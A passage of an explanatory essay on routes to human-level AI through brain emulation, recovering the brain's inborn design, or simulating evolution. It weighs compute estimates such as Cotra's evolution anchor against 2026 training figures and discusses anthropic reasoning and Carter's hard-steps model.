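Ruohan Zhang and colleagues argue in a 2026 review in *Nature Reviews Electrical Engineering* that all such models are limited by measurement. They reserve the term "digital twin" for a model of one living person that keeps updating as that person's brain changes, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*. They propose ranking models by how much biological data constrains them instead of by their number of neurons. On this scale, the Fudan simulation is only a partial counterpart of a brain. In a 2025 experiment, researchers came closer in one respect by using electrode data to update a model of macaque brains in real time, accurately enough to tell whether the animals were awake or anaesthetised.

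For humans, Zhang and colleagues expect a mixture of methods. Electron microscopy would supply exact wiring for a few small samples, statistical maps would cover larger areas, and MRI would tailor the model to the individual. This is a sensible plan for medicine, but most of the model's wiring would be typical rather than the patient's own. Electron microscopy works only on dead tissue, so a twin that tracks a living person must be built without the measurements needed to copy that person's brain.

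## Recovering the brain's design instead of copying its parts

An emulation copies a particular brain in its current state, including everything it has learned. Someone who only wants an intelligent machine could instead try to recover the brain's initial design, which includes its architecture (how its parts are laid out and connected), its rules for learning, and the goals that evolution built in. A new machine with the same design could then do its own learning. This avoids measuring every synapse in a person's brain, but it requires a theory of how the brain works, which proponents of emulation hoped to do without.

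Steve Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety, argues in *“Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” series just finished* that understanding the brain well enough to build something like it is "dramatically easier" than understanding it fully. He compares the easier task to knowing how to train an image-recognition network. The people who train one choose its layout and learning rule, but often can't say what a given connection does afterwards. If he is right, partial knowledge of the brain could speed up AI long before anyone can emulate a brain.

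### Neuroscience methods on a computer chip

Neuroscientists cannot easily check whether their methods recover a brain's design, because nobody knows what that design is. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried the methods on the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers understand completely. It was used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a near-identical chip ran Atari's game console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, traced its wiring and written a simulator that tracks all 3,510 of its transistors, which act as switches. Jonas and Kording simulated the first ten seconds of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They treated each game as a behaviour and each switching-on of a transistor as a spike.

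Engineering students learn that a processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, and carries it out with circuits such as registers, which store small numbers, and adders. A good method should at least point towards that description.

Neuroscientists often destroy part of a brain to see what the animal can no longer do. Jonas and Kording did the equivalent by jamming one transistor at a time and checking whether each game still drew its first picture. Jamming made no difference for 1,565 transistors, stopped all three games for 1,560, and stopped only one game for another 186. Transistors form simple circuits such as adders, and none is specialised for a particular game, but a researcher might conclude from these results that some are specialised for Donkey Kong.

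The other methods also gave results that looked like real neuroscience. Some transistors switched more often when the latest pixel had a certain brightness, but the five that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting it. Activity averaged over patches of the chip had rhythms like brain waves, but these rhythms were only by-products of the computation. A statistical test for influence between regions found some true links and missed others. The most successful method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Even so, none of these results revealed how the processor works.

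Jonas and Kording raise the main objections to their own comparison of a chip with a brain. Neurons are noisy and analogue, and a typical neuron has orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor. The brain evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip in a few years. Methods that fail on a chip might therefore work better on a brain. They reply that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, since it has one kind of transistor, no randomness and complete data.

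The choice of games is a more serious weakness, because a game uses many of the processor's functions at once. Jamming transistors would have revealed more if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Jonas and Kording accept this, but point out that neuroscientists can rarely isolate one operation in a brain. They add that anyone who already knew that processors contain adders could have searched for them. Lappalainen and colleagues had this kind of advantage when they built their fly-vision model, because they knew that the circuit detects motion.

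*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) still uses the chip as its clearest demonstration that mapping a structure does not explain its function. The example is fair, but the experiment also depended on a successful emulation. The simulator ran the games from the wiring map, without its builders having to specify what an adder is. This worked because they knew exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs, but nobody has equivalent knowledge for all the neurons of a worm or a fly.

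### How much design fits in a genome

The genome sets a limit on how much of the brain's design can be inherited. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compared its capacity with the information needed to list every synapse. The human genome has about 3 billion DNA letters, and each can be one of four, which takes two bits to record:

3 × 10⁹ letters × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits, or a little under a gigabyte.

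Zador assumes 100 billion neurons with a thousand synapses each. Naming the target of one synapse means picking one neuron out of 100 billion, which takes about 37 bits:

10¹⁴ synapses × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

The list is about 600,000 times too big to fit in the genome, slightly less than the "six orders of magnitude" that Zador gives. The real mismatch is larger, because the genome also encodes the rest of the body and many brain cells have more than a thousand synapses.

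The roundworm doesn't have this problem. Its genome holds about 200 million bits, and a table showing which of its 302 neurons connect would take only about 90,000.

The human genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain instead of a list of connections. Such rules can be very short. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size. A learning rule is also short, since experience supplies the rest.

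Zador argues from animal behaviour that much of what animals can do comes from growth rather than learning, though his arithmetic doesn't show how much comes from each. A colt walks within hours of birth. Related species of deer mice dig differently shaped burrows, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. In his view, evolution supplies a scaffold of useful circuits, which lets animals learn quickly.

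The genome holds at most one gigabyte of information, while emulating a human brain would need more than a million times as much memory. That is encouraging for anyone hoping to recover the brain's design, but even a short design can be hard to find. The genome also depends on living cells to carry out its instructions and, in humans, on years of upbringing to develop the mind.

### Squeezing a trained network through a small genome

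In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues tested whether a small set of rules can produce a large network that works without any training. They used two artificial neural networks, a large one that performs a task and a much smaller one that acts as its genome. Each neuron in the large network has a binary label, a bit like the molecular tags that help real neurons find their partners. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them.

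The researchers trained the large network briefly, then trained the small one to reproduce the large one's connection strengths. They used the small network's imperfect copy as the starting point for the next round. They repeated this 500 times for handwritten digits. In the table, compression is the size of the large network divided by the size of its genome.

| Task | Compression | Result before any further training | Ordinary network after training |
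|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% correct | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% correct | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% correct | 89% |
| BeamRider, a video game | About 3,500-fold | Nearly full performance | Full performance |
| Making a simulated cheetah run | 4.9-fold | Close to full performance | Full performance |

Guessing would score about 10% on the digits and the photographs, so most of the skill survived compression.

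The researchers had also hoped that compression would keep general lessons and discard the details of a task, but the results were mixed. A genome made from handwritten digits slightly slowed a network learning to recognise clothes. On the photographs, compressed networks started with a higher score but improved no faster than others. Compression did help when the researchers reused only the first layers of the photograph network, which detect simple visual features, to read house numbers. With only the first layer reused in compressed form, the new network reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 when they copied that layer uncompressed.

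Ordinary networks often moved the cheetah forward in odd ways, such as sliding it along on its back, whereas the compressed networks made it run normally. The compressed networks also adapted faster when gravity increased by half. A small genome seems to have made it harder to inherit tricks that work only in one setting.

These compression ratios are far below the 600,000-fold mismatch in the human brain, although larger networks may be more compressible. Shuvaev and colleagues also used gradient descent throughout instead of evolution, and wrote what each network had learned back into its genome, which animals can't do. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes a method closer to biology, in which Stöckl, Lang and Maass evolved only the probabilities that different types of neuron connect. The resulting spiking networks could control movement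 without learning. Together, these experiments make Zador's idea plausible for simple skills, but they don't come close to showing which rules the human genome contains.

### General learning with inborn rewards

Byrnes proposes that much of the knowledge we inherit from evolution takes the form of goals. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains and defends his account, in which the brain has two main parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, produces little of use at birth and learns from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly inborn. It runs reflexes and sends the signals that train the learning subsystem, such as rewards for food, warmth, play and company. A squirrel and a human have similar learning machinery, but different rewards lead one to bury nuts and the other to learn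 social skills.

But people also care about things evolution never encountered. Adam Marblestone, who used to work on neuroscience at Google DeepMind, gave an example in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, a December 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He would be ashamed if a famous AI researcher heard him misdescribe the researcher's theory, even though no gene can refer to podcasts or AI researchers.

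Byrnes's answer is a set of learned predictors that he calls Thought Assessors. Suppose something small and dark scuttles towards a child. An inborn circuit with its own crude vision makes the child flinch. Neurons in the learning subsystem learn to predict flinches from whatever else is active in the brain. Once the child has a concept of spiders, its connection to the predictor strengthens because it helps predict flinches. Later, hearing "there's a spider on your back" activates the concept, which activates the predictor, and the child recoils without seeing anything. The genome has to specify only the crude detector, the flinch and the general learning mechanism. Patel suggested that this would explain how such a small genome can build such a capable brain, since a reward can take as little as a line of code.

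Marblestone's favourite evidence comes from atlases that sort the cells of the mouse brain by which genes they use. Chen and Macosko (2026) report in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* that deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety of neurons, even though the cortex and cerebellum have far more of them. They argue that evolution enlarges the learning subsystem by repeating a few standard modules, but needs new cell types for each new instinct.

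The pattern fits the theory but would also fit others. The brainstem has to coordinate breathing, swallowing and much else, so it would need many specialised cells even if it never trained the cortex. Chen and Macosko also took the idea of the two subsystems from Byrnes, who helped them during the writing, so their interpretation is not independent support for the theory.

More direct evidence about the signals themselves indicates that animals have specialised training signals, some of which depend on things they have learned. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, the fly's learning centre. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond according to how closely a note matches an older tutor's song. These error signals are suppressed when the bird sings to a mate. This evidence is still well short of showing that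 a human brain has the hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors that Byrnes expects.

Many researchers reject Byrnes's starting point. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he lists most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, among his opponents, because they think the cortex contains specialised modules shaped by evolution. He also disagrees with people who compare evolution to the pretraining of an AI model and think the cortex has useful skills from the start. Face perception offers one test. Monkeys raised without seeing faces prefer them at first sight, which Zador takes as a sign of innate circuitry. This result fits Byrnes's view if the preference comes from the brainstem's own visual system. Recordings from newborn animals that traced the preference to ready-made face circuits in the cortex would be evidence against his view.

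Marblestone wants to map a whole mouse brain, the steering subsystem of a human, and the brains of several mammals with different social instincts. He thinks a focused effort costing between hundreds of millions and a few billion dollars could make real progress. If the theory is right, the species should differ most in their steering subsystems, and the maps should show many separate inborn signals, each paired with its own group of learning neurons. Researchers would then have to show that these neurons predict the response they are paired with, and that blocking one signal prevents one particular kind of learning.

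### Whether AI has needed neuroscience

Patel put to Marblestone the sceptical case that, since AI took the idea of the neuron from biology in the 1950s, researchers have tended to invent a method first and notice something similar in the brain afterwards. Marblestone largely agreed that the best current theories of brain computation came from AI. In 2019 the AI researcher Rich Sutton drew the "bitter lesson" that simple, general methods with enough computing power and data beat hand-crafted designs, including ones modelled on the brain. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, owes little to neuroscience.

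Some advances in AI did draw on research into brains and animal behavior. Convolutional networks, which transformed image recognition, look for the same features in every small patch of an image, an idea inspired by the visual cortex. Reinforcement learning, which trains programs through reward, drew on studies of animal learning. The DeepMind system that learned to play Atari games in 2013 replayed its past experience, much as the hippocampus seems to. But in each case AI borrowed a broad principle, and none of them required a map of the brain's wiring.

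Zador expected AI to need more such help. He argued that general intelligence is so closely tied to human abilities that only a machine structured like a brain could achieve it. In 2019 he wrote that neural networks could not approach a four-year-old's language or reasoning. Language models have since far surpassed a four-year-old at both, though their structure is quite unlike a brain's, which is strong evidence against his argument.

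The best remaining case for neuroscience is that people learn from much less data than language models do. Marblestone suspects that the difference lies in the brain's training signals, which AI researchers have explored less than architectures and learning rules. He may be right, but AI developers can also find better signals by trial and error, without waiting for brain maps. He concedes that the maps would matter little to AI if transformative systems arrive within a few years, though he guessed they would take closer to ten. He and Byrnes want to study the steering subsystem mainly because they think it could show how evolution gave people a concern for others, which a very capable AI might otherwise lack.

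## What it would cost to repeat evolution on a computer

Artificial evolution would spare researchers the work of figuring out the brain's design, because the search should find a design that works. But it would take an enormous amount of computing. Shulman and Bostrom tried to estimate how much by calculating what it would take to simulate all the nervous systems that natural selection acted on.

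### A billion years of insects

The estimate starts from the appearance of nervous systems, less than a billion years ago. This skips most of the history of life, including the evolution of the chemistry that powers cells, which a machine running on electricity doesn't need. It also leaves far fewer organisms to simulate, since about 5 × 10³⁰ bacteria and similar single-celled organisms are alive today, but only about 10¹⁹ insects.

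Shulman and Bostrom count neurons rather than animals, because they assume that testing a candidate means running its brain. Many small insects have only a few thousand neurons and a honeybee has almost a million. They credit every insect with as many as a fruit fly, which is deliberately generous:

10¹⁹ insects × 10⁵ neurons = 10²⁴ neurons.

They multiply this by ten to cover birds, mammals, reptiles, small crustaceans and other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than 10 million people, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons between them.

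To get through a billion years in one, the simulation has to run a billion times faster than life. The computing power required is therefore

10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ × the FLOPS needed to run one neuron at normal speed.

The last number varies by a factor of about 10¹⁰, depending on how much detail the model neuron has. Shulman and Bostrom give the result as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS.

The top of that range follows from their inputs, but the bottom doesn't. Their lowest estimate starts with a very simple neuron model, at 1,000 FLOPS, and takes off up to three orders of magnitude for models that treat groups of neurons as a unit. That leaves 1 FLOPS per neuron and a product of 10³⁴, a thousand times the printed figure of 10³¹. The printed figure would allow only one operation per neuron every 17 minutes of simulated time. Perhaps they subtracted the three orders of magnitude twice.

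| Model neuron | FLOPS per neuron | FLOPS to finish in a year | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated as a unit | 1 | 10³⁴ | 3 × 10⁴¹ |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Multi-compartment, most detailed | 12 billion | 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵¹ |

The last column multiplies the one before it by the 31.5 million seconds in a year.

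The correction matters for Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that another century of hardware progress would not provide enough computing power to repeat evolution. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and ordinary computers had been gaining an order of magnitude every 6.7 years. At that rate, reaching their printed low end of 10³¹ FLOPS would take about 100 years, so a century would very nearly be enough. Reaching the corrected low end of 10³⁴ would take about 120 years, and reaching the high end of 10⁴⁴ would take almost 190.

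### Cotra's evolution anchor

Ajeya Cotra made a similar calculation in 2020, in a forecast for Open Philanthropy of when "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, then worked out when somebody could afford it. As Epoch AI explains, she treated the human brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough, and considered six ways of estimating that amount, which she called biological anchors. The largest is the evolution anchor, which covers all the computation in animal brains since the first neurons.

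Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out her inputs. Animals with neurons have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds. The typical one was about as complex as a nematode worm, whose nervous system Cotra puts at 10,000 FLOPS, and about 10²¹ of them were alive at any moment:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOPS = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Using a worm as the typical animal is reasonable, though it looks odd. If a human brain does 10¹⁵ FLOPS, Carlsmith's central estimate, today's eight billion people together do almost as much computation as all the nematodes. The ten million people alive before farming would have done a thousandth as much as the nematodes.

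Cotra's 10⁴¹ is close to the corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, 3 × 10⁴¹. This is partly luck. With roughly 300 neurons per worm, she has about thirty times fewer neurons than they do, but spends about thirty times more on each. The agreement also disappears if neurons need more detail than the cheapest row of the table allows. (One later account of her forecast gives the anchor as 10⁴⁵, which doesn't match her inputs.)

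The $10,000 graphics processor that Carlsmith priced in 2020 would do about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year, so reaching 10⁴¹ FLOP in that time would take 30 billion billion of them.

Cotra gave the evolution anchor 10% of the weight in her forecast and treated it as a soft upper bound on the computation needed, because she assumed that human designers' methods would be at least as efficient as natural selection.

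### How much an engineer could save

A computer search for intelligence could probably avoid much of evolution's inefficiency. Natural selection favors animals that leave more offspring, and intelligence is often a poor way to do that. A cleverer animal may need more food and take longer to mature, and where most animals die young, they have little time to benefit from learning. Shulman and Bostrom add that much selection is driven by contests unrelated to thinking, such as the one between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and makes no use of the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects.

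An engineer could avoid much of this waste by selecting for intelligence directly, with tests that get steadily harder. When the population got stuck on a mediocre design, the engineer could make the search explore more widely. The tests could also be short, since finding out whether an animal can solve a puzzle doesn't require simulating its whole life.

Shulman and Bostrom did not know whether all this would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Savings of those sizes would reduce Cotra's anchor to 10³⁶, 10³¹ or 10¹⁶ FLOP. Carlsmith's graphics processor could perform 10¹⁶ FLOP in less than two minutes. The same savings would reduce the table's estimate for the most detailed neurons to 4 × 10⁴⁶, 4 × 10⁴¹ or 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

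An estimate this wide can neither support nor rule out the claim that repeating evolution will soon be affordable. Researchers have run evolutionary searches for far longer than two minutes without producing anything close to general intelligence, so if the saving of 25 orders of magnitude at the low end of the estimate is possible, nobody knows how to achieve it. Cotra allowed for better algorithms to reduce her anchor to about 10³⁶ FLOP by 2100, a reduction equal to the smallest of the three savings.

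### The price of a world

Both estimates cover only brains and leave out the bodies, surroundings and physics that a computer would also have to simulate. Jennifer Lin, whose review Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, pointed out that a rerun would need a rich environment, simulated senses and limbs to connect brains to it, and a space of possible brain designs as large as the one evolution searched. Lin thought the environment could account for a significant share of the total computation but did not estimate how much.

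Nuño Sempere suggested two points of comparison: the recommended hardware for Minecraft, which runs at about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOPS, and a supercomputer that simulated the Earth's atmosphere, which ran at about 4 × 10¹³ FLOPS. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running these machines for a billion years would take between 5 × 10²⁷ and 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Both amounts are negligible compared with 10⁴¹ FLOP.

That is too optimistic, because it includes only one Minecraft machine for 10²¹ worms. If each worm needed its own, simulating the world would take 50 million times as much computation as simulating the brains, and the total would rise to about 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP. But the worms could share a world. Giving that world as much computing power as the brains would provide 10²⁵ FLOPS. Spread over the Earth's surface of about 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres, this would give every plot ten metres square 2 × 10¹² FLOPS, or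 four times the power of the Minecraft machine. Simulating the world at that level of detail would only double the total computation.

Repeating evolution requires far more computation if the simulated world has to be accurate down to its molecules. The blogger Meandering Moose assumed one operation per atom per second for 10¹⁰ people with 10²⁸ atoms each, then multiplied by a million to account for other life and the surroundings. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, this comes to 10⁶⁰ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt note that one operation per atom is almost certainly too few, and that the factor of a million is arbitrary.

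Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the best environment for evolving intelligence would copy nature so closely. An artificial environment could, for example, reward abstract reasoning without also selecting for fast instincts and superb eyesight. They also considered using robots, which would avoid the need to simulate physics. But robots can't live faster than real time, so important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

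Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours looking for the least detailed world that could still produce intelligence, and gave up. They also saw a problem with the idea itself, because the anchor's credibility comes from what evolution actually used, and a simpler world replaces that with a guess about what would have been enough. Every saving in the previous section has the same problem.

Another approach is to estimate how much computation the Earth's energy supply could have powered. Ege Erdil started from the energy the planet receives from the sun, about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year, and the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit. Erdil reduced the result to account for the inefficiency of real systems and for energy that has no bearing on evolution, and got 10⁴⁵ FLOP over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical minimum with the energy that a human brain or body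 uses. They got 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP using the brain and 2 × 10⁴⁰ using the body, both slightly below Cotra's figure.

These limits are less firm than they look. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOPS on 20 watts, a billion years of sunlight could power about 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP of brain activity. The lower totals must therefore assume that only a tiny fraction of the sunlight powered computation, and that fraction is as much a matter of judgment as the number of worms. An energy budget also leaves out the computation needed to simulate the world, which can take far more energy than the real process did.

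### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, criticized the method in a 2021 essay. He argued that evolution and human researchers search for intelligence in such different ways that you can infer almost nothing about how much computation researchers will need from how much evolution used. He expected progress to come from new kinds of algorithm that nobody could yet describe. He compared extrapolating from the algorithms of 2020 to supposing that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could have matched a modern language model if run on a big enough computer.

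Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) reviews the dispute and gives Cotra's results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Yudkowsky thought these dates were too late. Alexander illustrates Yudkowsky's objection with a Victorian scientist who tries to predict the first spaceship by extrapolating the growth of ships until one is as big as the moon. The trend may be real, but the forecast doesn't account for the invention of the rocket.

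Cotra's defenders answer that an upper bound doesn't have to describe how AI will actually be built. If 10⁴¹ FLOP would be enough, a new invention can only reduce the amount needed. This is a fair defense of the evolution anchor, but a bound that requires more computation than anyone can perform this century gives little help in predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Yudkowsky made much the same criticism of the estimate as a whole.

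Shulman replied instead that new algorithms mostly follow new hardware. When researchers get more computing power, they soon find methods that make good use of it. If he is right, the timing of breakthroughs depends on computing power, and a forecast based on computing power can work without predicting what the breakthroughs will be.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) found that the kind of shift Yudkowsky described had not occurred, and that progress had been about as smooth and measurable as Cotra assumed. But her dates were some twenty years too late. This was mainly because she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, mostly on the basis of one paper about image recognition, and the real figure was about 200%. Together with growth in computing, that made the effective resources for training grow 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Yudkowsky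 was right that 2052 was too late, but the faster progress came from existing methods.

The evolution anchor contributed little to the error. Alexander points out that Cotra's highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so using only a middle one, based on the human brain, barely changes her forecast.

### What current models cost

AI companies usually keep secret how much computation they use to train their models, but in December 2026 Anthropic published some of this information. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models it released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes the further statement that many used "considerably less", and reports that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as the initial training on text. A commenter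 there noted that the largest models could have used more, because the statement covers only "most" of them.

Cotra's anchor is 10¹⁵ times larger than 10²⁶, but the comparison isn't quite fair because her anchor assumes the algorithms of 2020. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year for six years, 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would achieve as much as about 7 × 10²⁸ in 2020. The anchor would still be more than a trillion times higher.

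The lifetime anchor, which counts the computation one brain does while growing up, comes much closer. At 10¹⁵ FLOPS, a brain does 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 32 years, which is a hundredth of Kaplan's ceiling.

Claude models don't match people at everything, and a system that did might take more compute to train. But it would have to take a quadrillion times more for the evolution anchor to look like a sensible guess. The anchor has failed badly as a prediction of how much compute engineers would need, and Yudkowsky's complaint that the two searches have little in common looks right on this point. It has survived as an upper bound, but only because the true figure is turning out to be far lower.

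None of this reduces the computation needed to repeat evolution. Developers train language models with gradient descent instead of random variation and selection, and the models learn from an enormous quantity of human writing. People wrote it with brains that had already evolved, so developers who train on it avoid repeating some of the 10⁴¹ FLOP. A population of digital worms would have no such writing to learn from. The 10²⁶ figure also covers only the training of the finished model and leaves out earlier experiments and failed designs, while the evolution anchor includes every animal that died without descendants.

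The success of language models also cannot confirm that 10⁴¹ FLOP would be enough to evolve intelligence. That depends on whether a simulated world that takes little computation would be adequate, whether the search would be set up as well as natural evolution was, and whether evolution on Earth was lucky. Erdil estimated that allowing for luck could raise the requirement by up to six orders of magnitude. At the rate of progress that Shulman and Bostrom assumed, it would take about a century for affordable computation to grow by the 15 orders of magnitude between 10²⁶ and 10⁴¹ FLOP, and another 40 years for it to grow by six more.

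## What our own existence shows about how hard intelligence is to evolve

Estimates of the computing needed to repeat evolution assume that one rerun of Earth's history would be enough. If intelligence evolved here only through extraordinary luck, nearly every rerun would fail to produce it. Chalmers's evolutionary argument has the same weakness, because if evolution succeeded by luck, its success is no evidence that intelligence is easy to produce.

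Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In one, small improvements lead smoothly from the first nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. In the other, only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In either case, as long as there are enough planets for it to happen somewhere, every civilisation will find that evolution produced it. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only certain circumstances contain observers.

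In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar. If sonar were very hard to evolve, we would not expect to find it on Earth, so its presence here is some evidence that it isn't very hard to evolve. Intelligence is different because we could not have found ourselves on an Earth where it had failed to evolve.

### Two ways to reason about being an observer

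Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this effect. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers in your reference class, which might be all humans or all evolved intelligent beings. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), you also treat your existence as evidence that favours hypotheses on which more observers exist, other things being equal.

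Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with an example called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand, each in a numbered room. You know all this, and you then learn that your room is one of the first ten.

Under SSA, heads and tails are equally likely before you see the number. Heads then gives you a 100% chance of being in the first ten rooms, and tails gives you only 1%, so

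P(heads) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.01) = 100/101, or about 99%.

Under SIA, you start out thinking tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Seeing the room number then lowers the odds of tails by the same factor, so the two end up equally likely.

If the reference class is evolved civilisations, then under SSA our existence is no evidence about whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve, because every civilisation in that class evolved either way. Other facts about Earth can still be evidence about evolution. For example, if echolocation occurs on 1% of planets with observers under one hypothesis and on 100% under another, finding it on Earth multiplies the odds in favour of the second by 100.

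Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), our existence is almost conclusive evidence that intelligence is not hard to evolve. There would be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many civilisations if it were easy to evolve than if it were hard, so SIA raises the probability of "easy" relative to "hard" by that factor. Even if the biological evidence made "hard" a trillion trillion times as probable as "easy", someone who accepts SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve.

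However, SIA doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution, because if intelligence evolved quickly everywhere, few civilisations would find themselves on a planet as old as ours without seeing any aliens. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but nowhere near as rare as one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

Shulman illustrates the appeal of SIA with a radio show that tosses a coin, then phones one random number for heads or 100 for tails. If your phone rings, you should suspect tails. But people the show doesn't call can notice that they weren't called, whereas nobody can notice not having been created. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether this difference matters.

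Many people find SIA's conclusions hard to accept. If you give any chance at all to a world with infinitely many observers like you, SIA makes you certain that you live in one. Bostrom and Ćirković reject SIA in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption* and argue that a defence of it by the physicist Ken Olum fails. SIA has much the same problem when applied to evolution, because it gives a confident answer to a question about biology before anyone has examined the biological evidence.

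### Octopuses, crows and elephants

The selection effect guarantees that intelligence and everything it requires evolved at least once on the way to us, but not that any of it evolved twice. Under SSA, convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently develop the same ability, is therefore evidence that the ability is not extremely hard to evolve. This makes the octopus that Moravec described in 1976 better evidence for his case than humans are.

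The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and was also an ancestor of the roundworm. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago, and a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and have some sense of number. It would be very strange if all these lineages had needed extraordinary luck to evolve these abilities and had all got it on the same planet.

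Shulman and Bostrom point out limits to this evidence. A crow's brain might work in a way that evolution can't extend to human-level thought, much as a chess program can't easily be adapted to other tasks. The lineages could also share a lucky inheritance, which might include neurons. Eyes similarly evolved many times in very different forms, but they all use light-sensitive proteins that were already present in a common ancestor.

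No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, so the last stage of evolving it could be the hard one. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the first species to develop technology may prevent others from following. Humans have already caused mass extinctions, and all the other hominids have died out.

According to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025), Harvey Karten found in the 1960s that a region of the bird brain has circuits like those of the mammalian neocortex, the layered outer part that handles reasoning. He concluded that birds and mammals had inherited these circuits from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles later found that the two regions grow from different parts of the embryo and concluded that they evolved separately. If Karten was right, clever birds and clever mammals might owe their intelligence to a single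 lucky event.

Studies published in *Science* in February 2025 mostly support the view that birds and mammals evolved similar brain circuits separately. Fernando García-Moreno's team followed developing brain cells in chickens, mice and geckos. The finished circuits looked alike in birds and mammals, but they formed at different times, in different orders and in different places. Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues found that the similar circuits are made of different types of neuron. But a third study found that mice, chickens and humans share some of the DNA that guides the development of these regions. Birds and mammals also have similar inhibitory neurons.

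This strengthens the case that intelligence is easy to evolve, because evolution seems to have built such circuits twice. It also makes it less likely that crows think in some way unrelated to ours that could never reach the human level. The shared DNA and inhibitory neurons could still be a lucky inheritance, but octopus brains have little in common with ours except that they consist of neurons. Any lucky inheritance that all three groups share must therefore be at least 560 million years old.

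### Carter's hard steps

Timing is the other evidence that survives the selection effect. Life on Earth took about four billion years to produce a technological species, and the brightening sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable in about another billion. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that these periods are surprisingly similar, given that one depends on biology and the other on the physics of stars.

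If intelligence usually evolved in much less time than a planet's habitable lifetime, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. It would be a coincidence if the usual time matched that lifetime. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve, so most planets become uninhabitable first. On the few planets where it does evolve, it must do so within the habitable lifetime.

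In his model, evolution has to pass through n hard steps in order. Each would take longer than the planet's habitable lifetime on average, and has the same small chance of happening in any year once the previous one is complete. On the rare planets where all n steps happen in time, their dates are spread like n points thrown at random onto a line and then put in order. The points divide the line into n + 1 gaps, which are equal on average. If the habitable lifetime is T, then

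expected date of step m = m × T / (n + 1).

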